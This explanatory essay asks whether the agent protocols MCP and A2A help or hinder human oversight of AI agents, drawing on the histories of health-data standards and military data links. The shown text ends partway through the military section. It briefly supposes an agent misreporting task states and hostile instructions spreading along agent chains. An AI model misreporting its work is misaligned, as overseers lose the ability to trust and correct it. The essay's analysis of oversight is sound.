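# Does agent interoperability make AI systems easier or harder to oversee?

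## What are agent protocols, and what does overseeing agents involve?

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database or making a payment, in pursuit of a goal. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the form and order of messages between agents, or between an agent and the other software it uses. Companies adopt these protocols so that systems from different makers can exchange information and use what they receive, which is called interoperability. The two most important protocols at the end of 2026 are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025.

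Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight from Lisbon to Boston. She asks her travel company's agent to get her there by Friday noon for no more than $200 extra. That agent can't search the airline's seats, so it passes the search to the airline's agent, which finds a Thursday flight and reports that it costs $140 more. The travel company's agent then asks a payment firm's agent to charge her card. Agents from three companies have handled the request, and the only human instruction came at the start.

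A tool is software that an agent can call to get something done, like the seat search. Delegation is handing work to another agent, and a delegation chain is the sequence from the traveller through every agent that passes her request on. A2A Protocol's *What is A2A*, the project's introduction, uses a similar trip as its example, with separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. Without a common protocol, engineers must write custom code for each pair of agents. Ten companies that all want to connect to one another must build and maintain 45 connections (10 × 9 ÷ 2). With a common protocol, they need only ten interfaces, one for each company.

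### How MCP works

MCP has three parts. The host is the application that contains the AI model, in this case the airline's agent. The client is a connector inside the host that links it to a server, a program that offers data or functions. According to Model Context Protocol's official overview, a server can offer tools, which are functions for the model to execute; resources, which are data for the model or the user to read (such as the airline's fare rules); and prompts, which are ready-made messages and workflows (such as a template for handling a cancelled flight).

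The client asks the server for its list of tools and gets back a name, a description and the required inputs for each. The model picks one. The client sends the call, and the server runs the function and returns the result. A simplified call for the seat search looks like this, in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_seats",
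    "arguments": {"from": "LIS", "to": "BOS", "arrive_by": "2026-12-11T12:00"}
  }
}
```

A real call also carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. In the current version, the method and tool name must be repeated in headers outside the message body, so that a gateway, an intermediary through which messages pass, can route or refuse a call without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same version made MCP stateless. It removed the session identifier that linked a connection's calls, and each request now contains everything the server needs to answer it.

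Sometimes a tool needs an answer from a person before it can finish. The server then returns a request for input that contains the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer included. A payment tool could use this to ask the traveller whether she accepts the $140. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the same post that the company's tools will be able to ask users for confirmation before creating a paid project or deleting data.

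Nothing requires a server to ask, though. According to the overview, makers of host applications must get a user's explicit consent before any tool runs, and should distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. But the overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A host without a consent screen still sends valid messages.

### How A2A works

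A seat search is a simple request with a simple result. Rebooking a passenger is more open-ended. The airline's agent may need several minutes, ask a question, refuse, or do the work in a way the travel company did not expect. A2A is for jobs of this kind. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), summarizes the protocol as four objects.

An Agent Card is a machine-readable file at a fixed address on the airline's website. It lists the agent's identity and skills, where to reach it and how to log in. A message carries text, a file or structured data. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that changes as the work goes on. An artifact is what the task produces, in this case the new ticket.

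So the travel company's agent fetches the card, finds a rebooking skill on it, logs in and sends a message. Simplified:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-204",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Rebook K7Q2LM to reach Boston by Friday noon, at most $200 extra."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The airline's agent can answer immediately or open a task. The task moves from submitted to working, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause until the client supplies missing information or authorisation, with a separate state for each. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes these pauses as A2A's way of handling an approval in the middle of a job. The client can check the task's state at any time, subscribe to updates, or request cancellation.

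The client cannot see the airline's model, memory or tools. The airline's agent searches for seats over MCP inside the airline, and the travel company learns only what that agent returns. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as vertical and A2A as horizontal. One job will often use both protocols.

### Versions and use

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported A2A's move there in August 2026 and said the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since its launch in December 2025.

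MCP versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. A group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter each release. They plan to publish the next on 30 March 2027 and two a year after that, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. By November the stable version was 1.0.1 and 1.1 was a release candidate, Rijo writes. Products trail the specifications by some months. For example, JavaScript developers waited until July for a 1.0 toolkit, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*.

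The usual evidence of how widely MCP is used is downloads of the code libraries that developers build with. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts these at more than 400 million a month, a fourfold rise within the year, and the MCP project's own figure is close to half a billion. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same library again each time they build or test a program, so one busy team can account for thousands. A more telling figure comes from Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a company that sells software monitoring. In the MCP project's July post, Parker says that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on Honeycomb's service each month, and credits strong adoption of MCP.

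A2A has far more announced support than use. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud platforms. But backing a standard requires little of a company, and a cloud platform can support a protocol that few of its customers use. Rijo, writing for an advertising technology trade outlet, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

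A larger count, in API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Researchers checked every reachable host in a catalogue of 22,341 entries for Agent Cards and found 65, only ten of which a client following the specification could read. The usual faults were small, such as a list where the specification calls for a labelled object. They persisted because a company that publishes a broken card gets no error message and nobody checks its work. By then, 25,221 people had starred the specification on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A listing on a sister site, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, shows 421 providers with cards, 258 of which conform. It is unclear how much of the difference between the two counts comes from growth and how much from a wider search or different grading.

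Both counts miss private use. A company can share Agent Cards through a private registry or configure its agents to know about each other. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data firm, moved three specialist agents behind A2A for their own assistant. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to link its phone assistant, Celia, to the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect this way. That report comes from the protocol's promoters, but it names products, so it is better evidence of use than a membership list. The evidence suggests that MCP is in wide daily use and that a modest number of companies use A2A, much of it out of public view.

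Another protocol, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), competed with A2A until August 2025, when it merged into A2A. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) remains separate and is meant to let agents find and authenticate each other across the open internet. In *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026), David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that a "land grab" is under way.

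### The four abilities

Oversight of agents is the ability of the people responsible to see what an agent does, judge it, correct it and stop it. A protocol helps or harms oversight depending on how it affects each of these four abilities. Suppose the traveller's $140 becomes $1,400 somewhere along the chain.

The first ability is monitoring. Someone at the travel company, or more likely a program that alerts someone, watches the messages while the job runs and notices the figure before the payment goes through. To do this, the watcher must be able to read the messages and know what the traveller had agreed to.

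If nobody notices in time, people have to reconstruct what happened from an audit trail, a record of who did what, when and on whose authority. Here the record is split among three companies, which makes it hard to tell whether the airline's agent quoted the wrong fare or the travel company's agent misread a correct one. Eon's engineers had a milder form of this problem inside a single firm. Writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, they say they would choose A2A again, but that it did not carry the identity of the person asking or enough provenance (a record of where data came from and what was done to it) for a second person to check an answer.

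Correction means undoing the damage and fixing its cause. Issuing the refund may be easier than correcting the records, because the wrong fare may already be in an expense report or another agent's memory, and whoever issues the correction has to know where it went.

Stopping means halting the agents before the next charge. The travel company can shut down its own agent quickly, but it does not run the payment firm's agent, and a payment already under way may still finish. Stopping therefore includes revocation, which is the withdrawal of a credential or permission before it expires, and the other companies must honour that withdrawal for it to work.

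No single party in the example has all four abilities. The traveller can complain, the travel company can see its own messages, and the payment firm can block a charge without knowing why it was wrong. A protocol may well improve one ability and damage another, so whether a standard is "good for oversight" depends on which ability and which party one means.

### Two expectations

A common format could make agents easier to oversee. A monitoring team facing 45 private connections has 45 formats to decode, and whoever built each connection decided what to log, if anything. With one protocol, a single gateway or logging program can cover them all. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, make this case for nuclear reactor licensing, where a regulator and an applicant exchange thousands of formal questions. They propose that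 both sides' agents communicate over a specialised form of A2A, while people decide the points that matter for safety. They argue that because each message has a machine-readable field giving its type, an audit logger or access filter along the route can identify what the message requires without interpreting prose.

That argument holds for their system but is weaker for A2A in general, which standardises a message's structure but lets the sender decide how to write its content. In the rebooking message above, the $200 limit is written in an English sentence. A logger can extract the message's identifier with certainty, but it has to interpret the sentence to find the spending limit, which is what Dave and colleagues want to avoid. Their messages are fully typed because they added a regulatory vocabulary on top of the protocol.

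The other expectation is that connecting agents will spread failures. A wrong fare reaches the payment firm in a valid message, perhaps within a second. The connections that carry useful results between companies will also carry mistakes and hostile instructions, and a flaw in a library that half the industry uses is present in all of those companies' systems at once.

John Palfrey and Urs Gasser discuss this tension in *Interop* (2012), which divides interoperability into layers of technology, data, people and institutions. Two systems can exchange data flawlessly while the people using them misunderstand each other, or while no law or contract settles who is responsible. Palfrey and Gasser credit interoperability with gains in innovation and consumer choice, but they argue that more of it is not always better, because tighter connection also brings security and privacy risks and can make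 a whole system more fragile. They see the right degree of connection as a design choice that differs from case to case. MCP and A2A mostly address the technology and data layers, but oversight depends heavily on people and institutions.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained how this fragility arises in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He classifies systems by whether their parts interact in simple, expected sequences or in complex ways that operators cannot foresee, and by how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, there is little slack, and any buffers must be designed in from the start. A loosely coupled system leaves people room to improvise. A university, for example, can keep running when a lecturer is away for a week.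 Perrow argues that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will occasionally combine in ways nobody anticipated and spread before anyone can intervene. He calls such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Chains of agents come close to this description on complexity, because agents that find each other by reading cards can form combinations that no engineer tested. How tightly they are coupled depends on settings. Ghumare notes that A2A's basic send call makes the client wait by default until the task ends or pauses, which ties one company's agent to the pace of another's. The pause for missing input loosens the coupling by adding slack at a point where a person could check the task. Many of the things agents do can also be reversed, unlike a meltdown; for example, the airline can cancel a wrong ticket.

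Perrow's remark about control may be the more troubling one for agents. He observed that complex systems need people close to the problem who are free to use their judgement, while tightly coupled systems need quick, central command, so an organisation running a system with both traits cannot fully meet both needs. The rebooking chain has no central command, because each of the three companies controls only its own agent and can only send requests to the others.

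Both expectations could be true. A common protocol could give overseers a far better view of failures while also letting those failures move faster and further. Much would then depend on whether overseers see a failure in time and can act on another company's agent. The first expectation would be doubtful if products that follow the standard left overseers unable to read what matters or to combine their records. The second would be doubtful if errors stopped at company boundaries as often with a common protocol as without one. Agent protocols have about two years of history, but hospitals and armed forces have been connecting their systems through common data standards for decades.

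## What did shared health-data standards do to oversight?

Hospitals had the problem of private connections decades before agents did. The computers in a laboratory, a pharmacy and a ward usually came from different makers, and engineers had to build a link for each pair. In 1987 a group of hospitals and suppliers founded Health Level Seven (HL7) to write a common format, and the second version of it still carries much of the traffic inside hospitals. A version 2 message is a few lines of text divided by vertical bars. This line reports a blood test:

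```
OBX|1|NM|2823-3^Potassium^LN||5.9|mmol/L|3.5-5.1|H|||F
```

The code 2823-3 means potassium in LOINC, an international catalogue of tests. The value is 5.9, and the normal range ends at 5.1. H marks the result as high, and F marks it as final. A program can warn a doctor about this result without interpreting any prose.

Version 2 leaves much to local agreement, so two hospitals that both use it may still need an engineer to make their messages compatible. HL7's newer standard is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), first published for trial use in 2014. It divides a medical record into small units called resources, such as a patient, a test result or a prescription. Each has a standard layout and a web address, so an app or another hospital can fetch it much as a browser fetches a page.

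Exchange has grown a lot since then, helped by federal payments and certification rules. According to survey figures from the US health department's technology office, 70% of general hospitals in 2023 sent, received, looked up and integrated outside records at least sometimes, up from 46% in 2018. But only 42% of hospitals said their clinicians routinely used outside information when treating patients.

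### One record request

Suppose a woman from Portland collapses on a visit to Denver, and the emergency doctor needs to know what drugs she takes. The Denver hospital's system looks her up by name and date of birth, gets an identifier from her hospital in Portland, and asks for her current prescriptions:

```
GET /MedicationRequest?patient=4711&status=active
```

The Denver system sends its request with proof of its identity and a code for the purpose, in this case treatment. Portland's server checks both and returns a list of drugs, each identified by a code. Denver's software can then compare any new prescription with that list before the doctor signs it.

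FHIR has a resource called AuditEvent for recording that this happened. Portland's might look like this, much simplified:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "code": "search",
  "recorded": "2026-11-03T02:14:09Z",
  "agent": [{"who": "Emergency physician, Denver"}],
  "source": {"observer": "Record server, Portland"},
  "authorization": "treatment",
  "patient": "Patient/4711",
  "outcome": "success"
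}
```

An AuditEvent record must include the kind of event, when the system recorded it, who took part and which system made the record. The purpose, patient and outcome are optional, since the same format also covers logins and system failures, which involve no patient. But a record that omits the patient is still valid, and nobody who searches the log for that patient will find it. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* classes the format as trial use in the current release. The ballot draft of the next release marks it as normative, which would commit HL7 to keeping it stable.

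Another resource, Provenance, records where data came from. If the Denver doctor copies the Portland list into the local record, a Provenance entry can name the doctor, point to the list in Portland and carry a digital signature. Only the item described and one responsible party are mandatory. HL7 does not require every system to keep old versions, and a reference to a source must identify it but need not link to anything a reader can open. A reviewer a year later may therefore know exactly which list the doctor copied but be unable to see what was on it that night.

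FHIR does not require a hospital to keep either kind of record. Each server publishes a list of the resources it supports, and it can leave out both. Stricter rules come from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an industry body that writes detailed instructions for using standards such as HL7's. Its Audit Trail and Node Authentication profile (ATNA) has the two machines prove their identities to each other and send records of relevant events to an audit repository. Denver and Portland each keep a record, so an investigator who finds a gap in one log can check the other. A product that claims compliance must support every transaction IHE requires for its role but can leave out the optional ones.

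Using ATNA is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Swiss rules require its audit events, according to *Record Audit Event*, technical guidance from CARA, which runs the electronic patient record in western Switzerland. The guidance also says that every program using CARA's medication service must send an audit event for each transaction.

ATNA originally standardised how systems create and send audit records, but not how anyone retrieves them. An auditor with records in four suppliers' repositories could face four different ways of searching them. IHE's later supplement, *Add RESTful Query and Feed to ATNA*, adds a common search using FHIR's AuditEvent. The profile's writers had evidently thought more about creating an audit trail than about the person who would follow it, and designers of agent logs could easily do the same.

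### What US law requires

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its security rule requires hospitals to have some means to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule does not specify which events to record or what format to use, so two hospitals can both comply with logs that nobody could combine. A separate provision requires hospitals to review their logs regularly.

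Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million in 2017 after the federal health department said it had failed to review its activity records regularly, even though it had identified this risk in its own assessments. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day for a year, affecting 80,000 people.

Patients have a weaker tool. HIPAA lets them request an accounting of disclosures, a list of the outside parties that received their data in the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the hospital's own operations, which make up most disclosures. The accounting rule therefore gives the woman from Portland no right to learn of the Denver request, though Portland's log may show it. Congress told the health department in 2009 to end this exemption for electronic records.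 The department proposed in 2011 to let patients see the name of each person who had opened their record. Hospitals objected to the cost, and in 2018 the department announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

Reading access logs does catch people who open records improperly. In a trial at a large academic hospital, reported by John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai in *JAMA Network Open* (2022), monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened records without an apparent reason. Of the 219 who were emailed a warning, 4 (2%) did it again, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who were not. Culbertson ran the company that sells the software, so he had an interest in the result, but such a large difference is hard to dismiss. The software could identify these employees because it had data on where they worked and which patients they were treating. An outside auditor with only the access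 log would have found this much harder.

### Estonia's signed logs

Estonia gives both auditors and citizens more evidence to check. Since 2001 its public bodies have exchanged data through X-Road, shared software that now connects government registers, hospitals, banks and many other organisations. Each member runs a security server. When a family doctor's system requests a record from the national health database, the clinic's server signs the request with the clinic's key, and the database's server verifies it and signs the reply. Both servers log the exchange, and an outside time-stamping service certifies when it took place. If the clinic later altered its copy or denied making the request, the signature and the other copy would contradict it. Messages go directly between members without passing through the central operator, which distributes the list of trusted members.

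The signature proves which organisation asked, but not that the employee had a good reason. A message can carry the employee's identifier, but the clinic fills it in. Estonia therefore relies on people to notice improper queries about themselves. Citizens can log in to the state portal and open the data tracker, which lists which bodies have looked up their data and when. The health portal has a similar list for medical records. The tracker covers only databases whose owners have connected to it, and by law it omits some queries, such as those in a criminal investigation.

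Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate has fined health workers and police officers for looking people up without a work reason, and some of those cases began when a person saw an unfamiliar name in their own log and complained. These individual cases are evidence that the page works, but they don't show how much misuse goes unnoticed. Victims are well placed to recognise snooping by a curious neighbour or former partner, but a query from a clinic they once visited would look normal to them even if the clinic had no reason to make it.

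### Orders that went nowhere

An overseer needs to find more than misuse. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, has had two long failures in which nobody did anything improper and the software gave no sign of trouble. Both came after the VA replaced an old record system with one from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

The new system went live in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020. A doctor who ordered a scan or a follow-up visit had to choose a location from a drop-down list, which included some that Cerner had not matched to that kind of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the system accepted the signature and showed the order as successful. But the order went to a list called the unknown queue, which the hospital's staff could not see, and never reached the clinic that should have acted on it.

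By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had ended up in the unknown queue, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022). Clinicians carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events. They classed 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor, meaning no injury and no extra care. In one of the major cases, a doctor ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless man at risk of suicide, but nobody booked it. The man later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand, and a hospital admitted him.

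Patients exposed the fault by asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the system went live, and by the next day Cerner's service desk had found more than 2,000 lost orders. The repair took far longer, with doctors getting no warning for unmatched locations until February 2022 and staff unable to list the contents of the queue themselves until that March. In June a senior official told inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had counted 522 that morning.

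The department's deputy secretary disputed the report, blaming mainly data-entry errors and arguing that the radiology orders did not belong in the total. VA OIG answered the first point well by noting that the old system would have warned the doctor and refused the signature. The radiology total is a poorer measure of harm than the 149 adverse events, because some radiology staff could find unprocessed orders in a separate list and one large batch dated from the changeover between systems. The count of adverse events came from the department's own clinicians, and the inspectors did not verify it independently.

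The unknown queue was inside one supplier's product, so a shared standard did not cause it. But any system that passes work along can similarly report that the work was accepted when the sender needs to know whether it was delivered. A2A's task states give a client more information than the doctors in Spokane had, as long as the receiving agent reports them truthfully.

### The wrong number in a valid message

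The other VA failure did cross between systems. When a hospital on the new system prescribed a drug, the system sent the department's identifying number for that drug to a shared database in an HL7 message. The 166 medical centres still on the old system used that database for automated safety checks, which compare a new prescription with the patient's other drugs and allergies.

Because of an error in Oracle's code, when the department's mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, different drugs could reach the database under the same number. The pharmacy still mailed the correct medicines. But if the patient then visited a hospital on the old system, the safety check there could test a new drug against one the patient had never taken and miss one the patient took every day.

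VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how this began in October 2020 and went unnoticed until 31 March 2023, when a clinician at a hospital on the old system got a warning about an interaction between two drugs that do not interact. Staff saw that the warning was wrong, and specialists traced it to the identifiers within hours. It was lucky that the error produced a false alarm, because if it had suppressed a true one, the prescription would have looked safe to the clinician.

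The tests before launch missed the fault because they checked whether data arrived in the database, but not whether it was still accurate when a hospital on the old system used it. About 120,000 patients had wrong data, and about 67,000 of them had since received prescriptions at a hospital on the old system. Investigators then found further faults, including missing and duplicated allergy records. The department could not work out whom these had affected, so it counted everyone with a prescription or an allergy recorded at a site on the new system as at risk, about 250,000 people. At the end of 2023 it still did not know how many had been harmed. The report describes one patient with adrenal insufficiency who did not receive a lifesaving drug on admission, after inaccurate medication data influenced their care.

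Correction was the weakest part. One alert clinician and a day's work were enough to find the cause, but dealing with the copies of the wrong data took nearly two years. Oracle repaired the code within a week, but that did not correct the wrong numbers already in the database. The department asked Oracle to send corrected data, then withdrew the request and waited for the old prescriptions to expire. Meanwhile it told clinicians to check for interactions by hand and had no process for finding out whether they did. VA OIG closed its recommendation on notifying patients in November 2024, the one on correcting the data in February 2025, and the last of the nine that August.

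Connection both helped and hurt oversight in this case. The safety check that gave the false warning existed only because hospitals shared their prescriptions, and without it each site would have known even less about what the others had prescribed. Clinicians had good reason to trust the check, which is partly why the fault could last so long.

### Taking the requester's word

In the Denver example, Portland released a medical record because another system sent a code meaning "treatment". National exchange of records in the United States depends heavily on such codes. Carequality, a set of shared contracts and technical rules, connects networks whose members have never dealt with each other. TEFCA is its government-backed counterpart. Each network vets its own customers, and the other networks rely on that vetting. A hospital is expected to answer requests for records when the stated purpose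 is treatment, and it has no practical way to investigate each one.

Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital records, is involved in two lawsuits over this arrangement, one as defendant and one as plaintiff. Particle Health, a start-up that retrieves records through the networks for its clients, sued Epic in September 2024. That spring, Epic had cut off some of those clients, saying they appeared to be requesting records under the label of treatment when they wanted them for something else. Particle Health (2024) accused Epic of abusing its power over hospital records to shut out a competitor in the market for payer platforms, the software insurers use to retrieve and analyse records in bulk. Epic sells a payer platform too.

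In September 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim that Epic had made illegal agreements but let the monopolisation claims proceed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. Both sides welcomed the ruling. Epic stressed that most of the claims had been dismissed, while Healthcare Dive quoted Particle's chief executive, Jason Prestinario, as "very pleased" that the central ones could proceed. Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* reported that the judge limited the first round of evidence to whether payer platforms are a separate market. If they are not, the case could end before anyone examines whether Epic's suspicions were sincere.

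Epic and four healthcare organisations brought the other case in January 2026. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, which connects other companies to both frameworks. Epic (2026) alleges that Health Gorilla's clients improperly obtained nearly 300,000 records of patients at organisations that use Epic, and an unknown number from elsewhere, including the VA. According to National Law Review's (2026) account of the complaint, the clients said the records were for treatment, but they were used to identify people who might join mass injury lawsuits. HIPAA Journal reports that Epic also alleges that some clients sent documents of no medical value back into the exchange as "clinical camouflage", to look like working clinics, and that when a company came under suspicion, the people behind it set up a new one.

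One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in March that it had falsely presented itself as providing treatment, MedCity News (2026) reported. It had passed records to law firms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026). A permanent injunction now bars the company from requesting records through Health Gorilla's Carequality connection and orders it to delete the records it has, as Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) describes.

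Health Gorilla denies the allegations and has asked the court to dismiss them. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, argues that Epic should have used the frameworks' own procedures and that bypassing them "risks destabilizing systems" on which patients depend. An Epic spokesperson replied that Health Gorilla's motion rests on a lack of actual knowledge of wrongdoing. Both statements appear in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. The case is pending, according to *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, an entry in the case list kept by the Sequoia Project, which coordinates TEFCA.

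GuardDog's admission shows that a company can get real patient records by stating a false purpose. The court has yet to decide whether Health Gorilla is responsible. An audit log would not have helped much with GuardDog, because even an accurate log would list "treatment" as the purpose of every request. Patients would not have seen the requests in a HIPAA accounting of disclosures either, because it leaves out disclosures for treatment.

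Even the identity of a requester can be uncertain. Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records. Olsen (2026) reports in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that Epic dropped those claims in June and that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. If that is true, someone the company cannot identify obtained medical records from hospitals in its name.

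Epic was able to spot suspicious requests and cut off Particle's clients because so many hospitals use its software, but it also competes with Particle, which leaves it open to the charge of acting in its own interest. A neutral referee would be less open to that charge but would see less of the traffic. The same conflict of interest could arise with agents if the large cloud companies, which sell their own agents, also decide whose agents may connect.

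### A shared hub and a few apps

Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims, payments and prescriptions between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to enter through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, as UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate that May. Nine days later they released ransomware, and the company disconnected its systems to contain the damage. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% reported a direct impact on patient care. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. It later estimated that the data theft affected about 193 million people, more than half the US population.

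Because claims travel in a standard format, hospitals could in principle have sent them through another intermediary, but most found this difficult. Switching during the crisis required new contracts, enrolment with each insurer and tests, so the standard format mainly helped hospitals that already had a second connection. A gateway that checks and logs every message between agents would appeal to both overseers and attackers because everything passes through it.

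The security researcher Alissa Knight tested three FHIR interfaces in live use, run by smaller companies that gather records from many providers and offer them to apps. Her report, *Playing with FHIR* (2021), was sponsored by Approov, which sells protection for mobile apps and the interfaces they use. With a single patient's login, she could reach about 4 million records of patients and clinicians. The servers checked that she had logged in but not that the records she requested belonged to that patient. Just over half of the mobile apps she examined had access keys written into their code.

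Knight chose the three interfaces herself, and her sponsor had a product to sell, so her results cannot show how common such flaws are. But the flaw is familiar and easy to confirm. She found that the hospital record suppliers' own systems were better protected, and attributed the weakness to the companies that collected data from them. FHIR recommends access controls but leaves each implementer to enforce them, as MCP does with consent. A hospital can therefore protect a record well and still lose control of it once a patient's app has fetched a copy.

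### Coded fields and free text

Most of these cases come from a setting that is easier to oversee than a chain of agents. The potassium result has a code, a number, a unit and a range, and a drug has an identifier that software can look up. When the VA's specialists finally had a reason to look, they could show that two drugs carried the same number, and no one could argue that the message meant something else. In the airline rebooking request, however, the $200 limit is written as an English sentence. If the airline's agent applies the limit to the fare but not the taxes, a reviewer has to decide whether that was an error before anyone can search for similar cases.

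The contrast is not absolute, since doctors write long notes in ordinary language and MCP tool calls have typed fields much like FHIR's. An AI model that reads a message may also detect problems a fixed program would miss, such as a clinic with no patients requesting thousands of records. The VA's wrong identifiers went undetected for more than two years even though the data was about as well suited to automatic checking as any, so free text alone cannot explain why such faults last.

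The difference in what the systems do probably matters more. A FHIR server returns the prescriptions it is asked for, and a clinician decides what to do with them. IHE could list the events that a hospital system should log because such a system performs a limited set of operations. An agent that receives the same prescriptions might decide to contact the pharmacy, book an appointment or pass them to another agent, and nobody writing a logging rule can list those choices in advance. Another difference is that some patients in Spokane knew they were supposed to have a scan and asked where it was. The traveller knows she should have a ticket by Friday, but she doesn't know which messages the three agents were supposed to exchange, so she won't notice if one goes missing.

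## What did shared military data links do to oversight?

An air-defence crew may have about a minute to decide whether a mark on a screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, whereas a clinician who sees a false drug warning can stop and look into it. Armed forces have spent decades connecting their radars so that crews can also use other units' information when they make this decision, and they investigate at length when a crew gets it wrong. Most of the data on these networks comes in coded fields, as hospital test results do, so free text had little to do with the failures.

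### How Link 16 and IFF work

Link 16 is an encrypted radio network on which US and allied ships, aircraft and ground units share data about the objects around them. It divides each second into 128 time slots, and each unit transmits in the slots planners have assigned it. The messages have fixed formats, so a Norwegian frigate can read what an American aircraft sends.

Many of these messages describe tracks, which are sets of data about a single object, each filed under a track number. If a destroyer's radar picks up an aircraft 80 miles away, the destroyer files it under a number such as 04512 and broadcasts the aircraft's position, course, speed and identity, which might be friend, hostile, neutral or unknown. A cruiser whose own radar can't reach the aircraft then has it on screen too. Units also broadcast their own position and identity in precise participant location and identification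 (PPLI) messages, so everyone on the network can see where a fighter with a working terminal is.

IFF (identification friend or foe) is a separate, older system. One unit sends a coded radio challenge to an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder automatically returns a coded reply. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes the four modes that American fighters could use in the 1990s. Mode I had only 32 possible codes. Mode II had 4,096 and identified a particular aircraft. Civilian aircraft also used Mode III. Mode IV was encrypted and worked only if both sides had loaded compatible codes. A valid Mode IV reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves very little, because the aircraft could be hostile, civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code.

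A shared picture can be wrong even when every unit reports exactly what its equipment shows. Suppose the destroyer and the cruiser detect the same aircraft, but the cruiser's radar is slightly misaligned and places it three miles further north. Software on each ship compares the tracks arriving over the network with the ship's own. If two tracks are close enough, the software merges them under one number. Otherwise one aircraft appears as two. A delay can have the same effect, since a jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers a mile every six seconds.

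An aircraft can also get the wrong identity or lose its identity, because the software stores identities by track number. When a friendly and a hostile aircraft fly close together and then separate, the software may swap their numbers, giving each the other's identity. If the radar loses an aircraft and finds it again a minute later, the software may give it a new number with no identity attached.

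### Measuring the picture

*Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (SIAP System Engineering Task Force, 2003), written by engineers from the US armed forces, defines a set of measures for these errors. The title refers to the goal of giving every unit the same picture of the sky.

Completeness is the share of real aircraft in an area that have at least one track. Clarity has two parts, the number of tracks per tracked aircraft (ideally one) and the share of tracks that match no aircraft. Continuity is how well each aircraft keeps the same track number over time. The task force calls identification accuracy "ID correctness" and defines it as the share of tracked aircraft with a correct identity. An aircraft with two tracks, one labelled friend and the other hostile, is classed as ambiguous rather than correct.

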